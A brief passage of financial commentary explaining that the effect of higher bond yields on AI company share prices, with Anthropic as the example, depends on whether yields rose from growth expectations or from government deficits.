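The effect of higher yields on AI share prices depends on why yields have risen. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow faster, higher revenue could make up for the higher discount rate. If deficits are responsible, Anthropic's future cash is worth less today, with no improvement in its forecast to make up for it.
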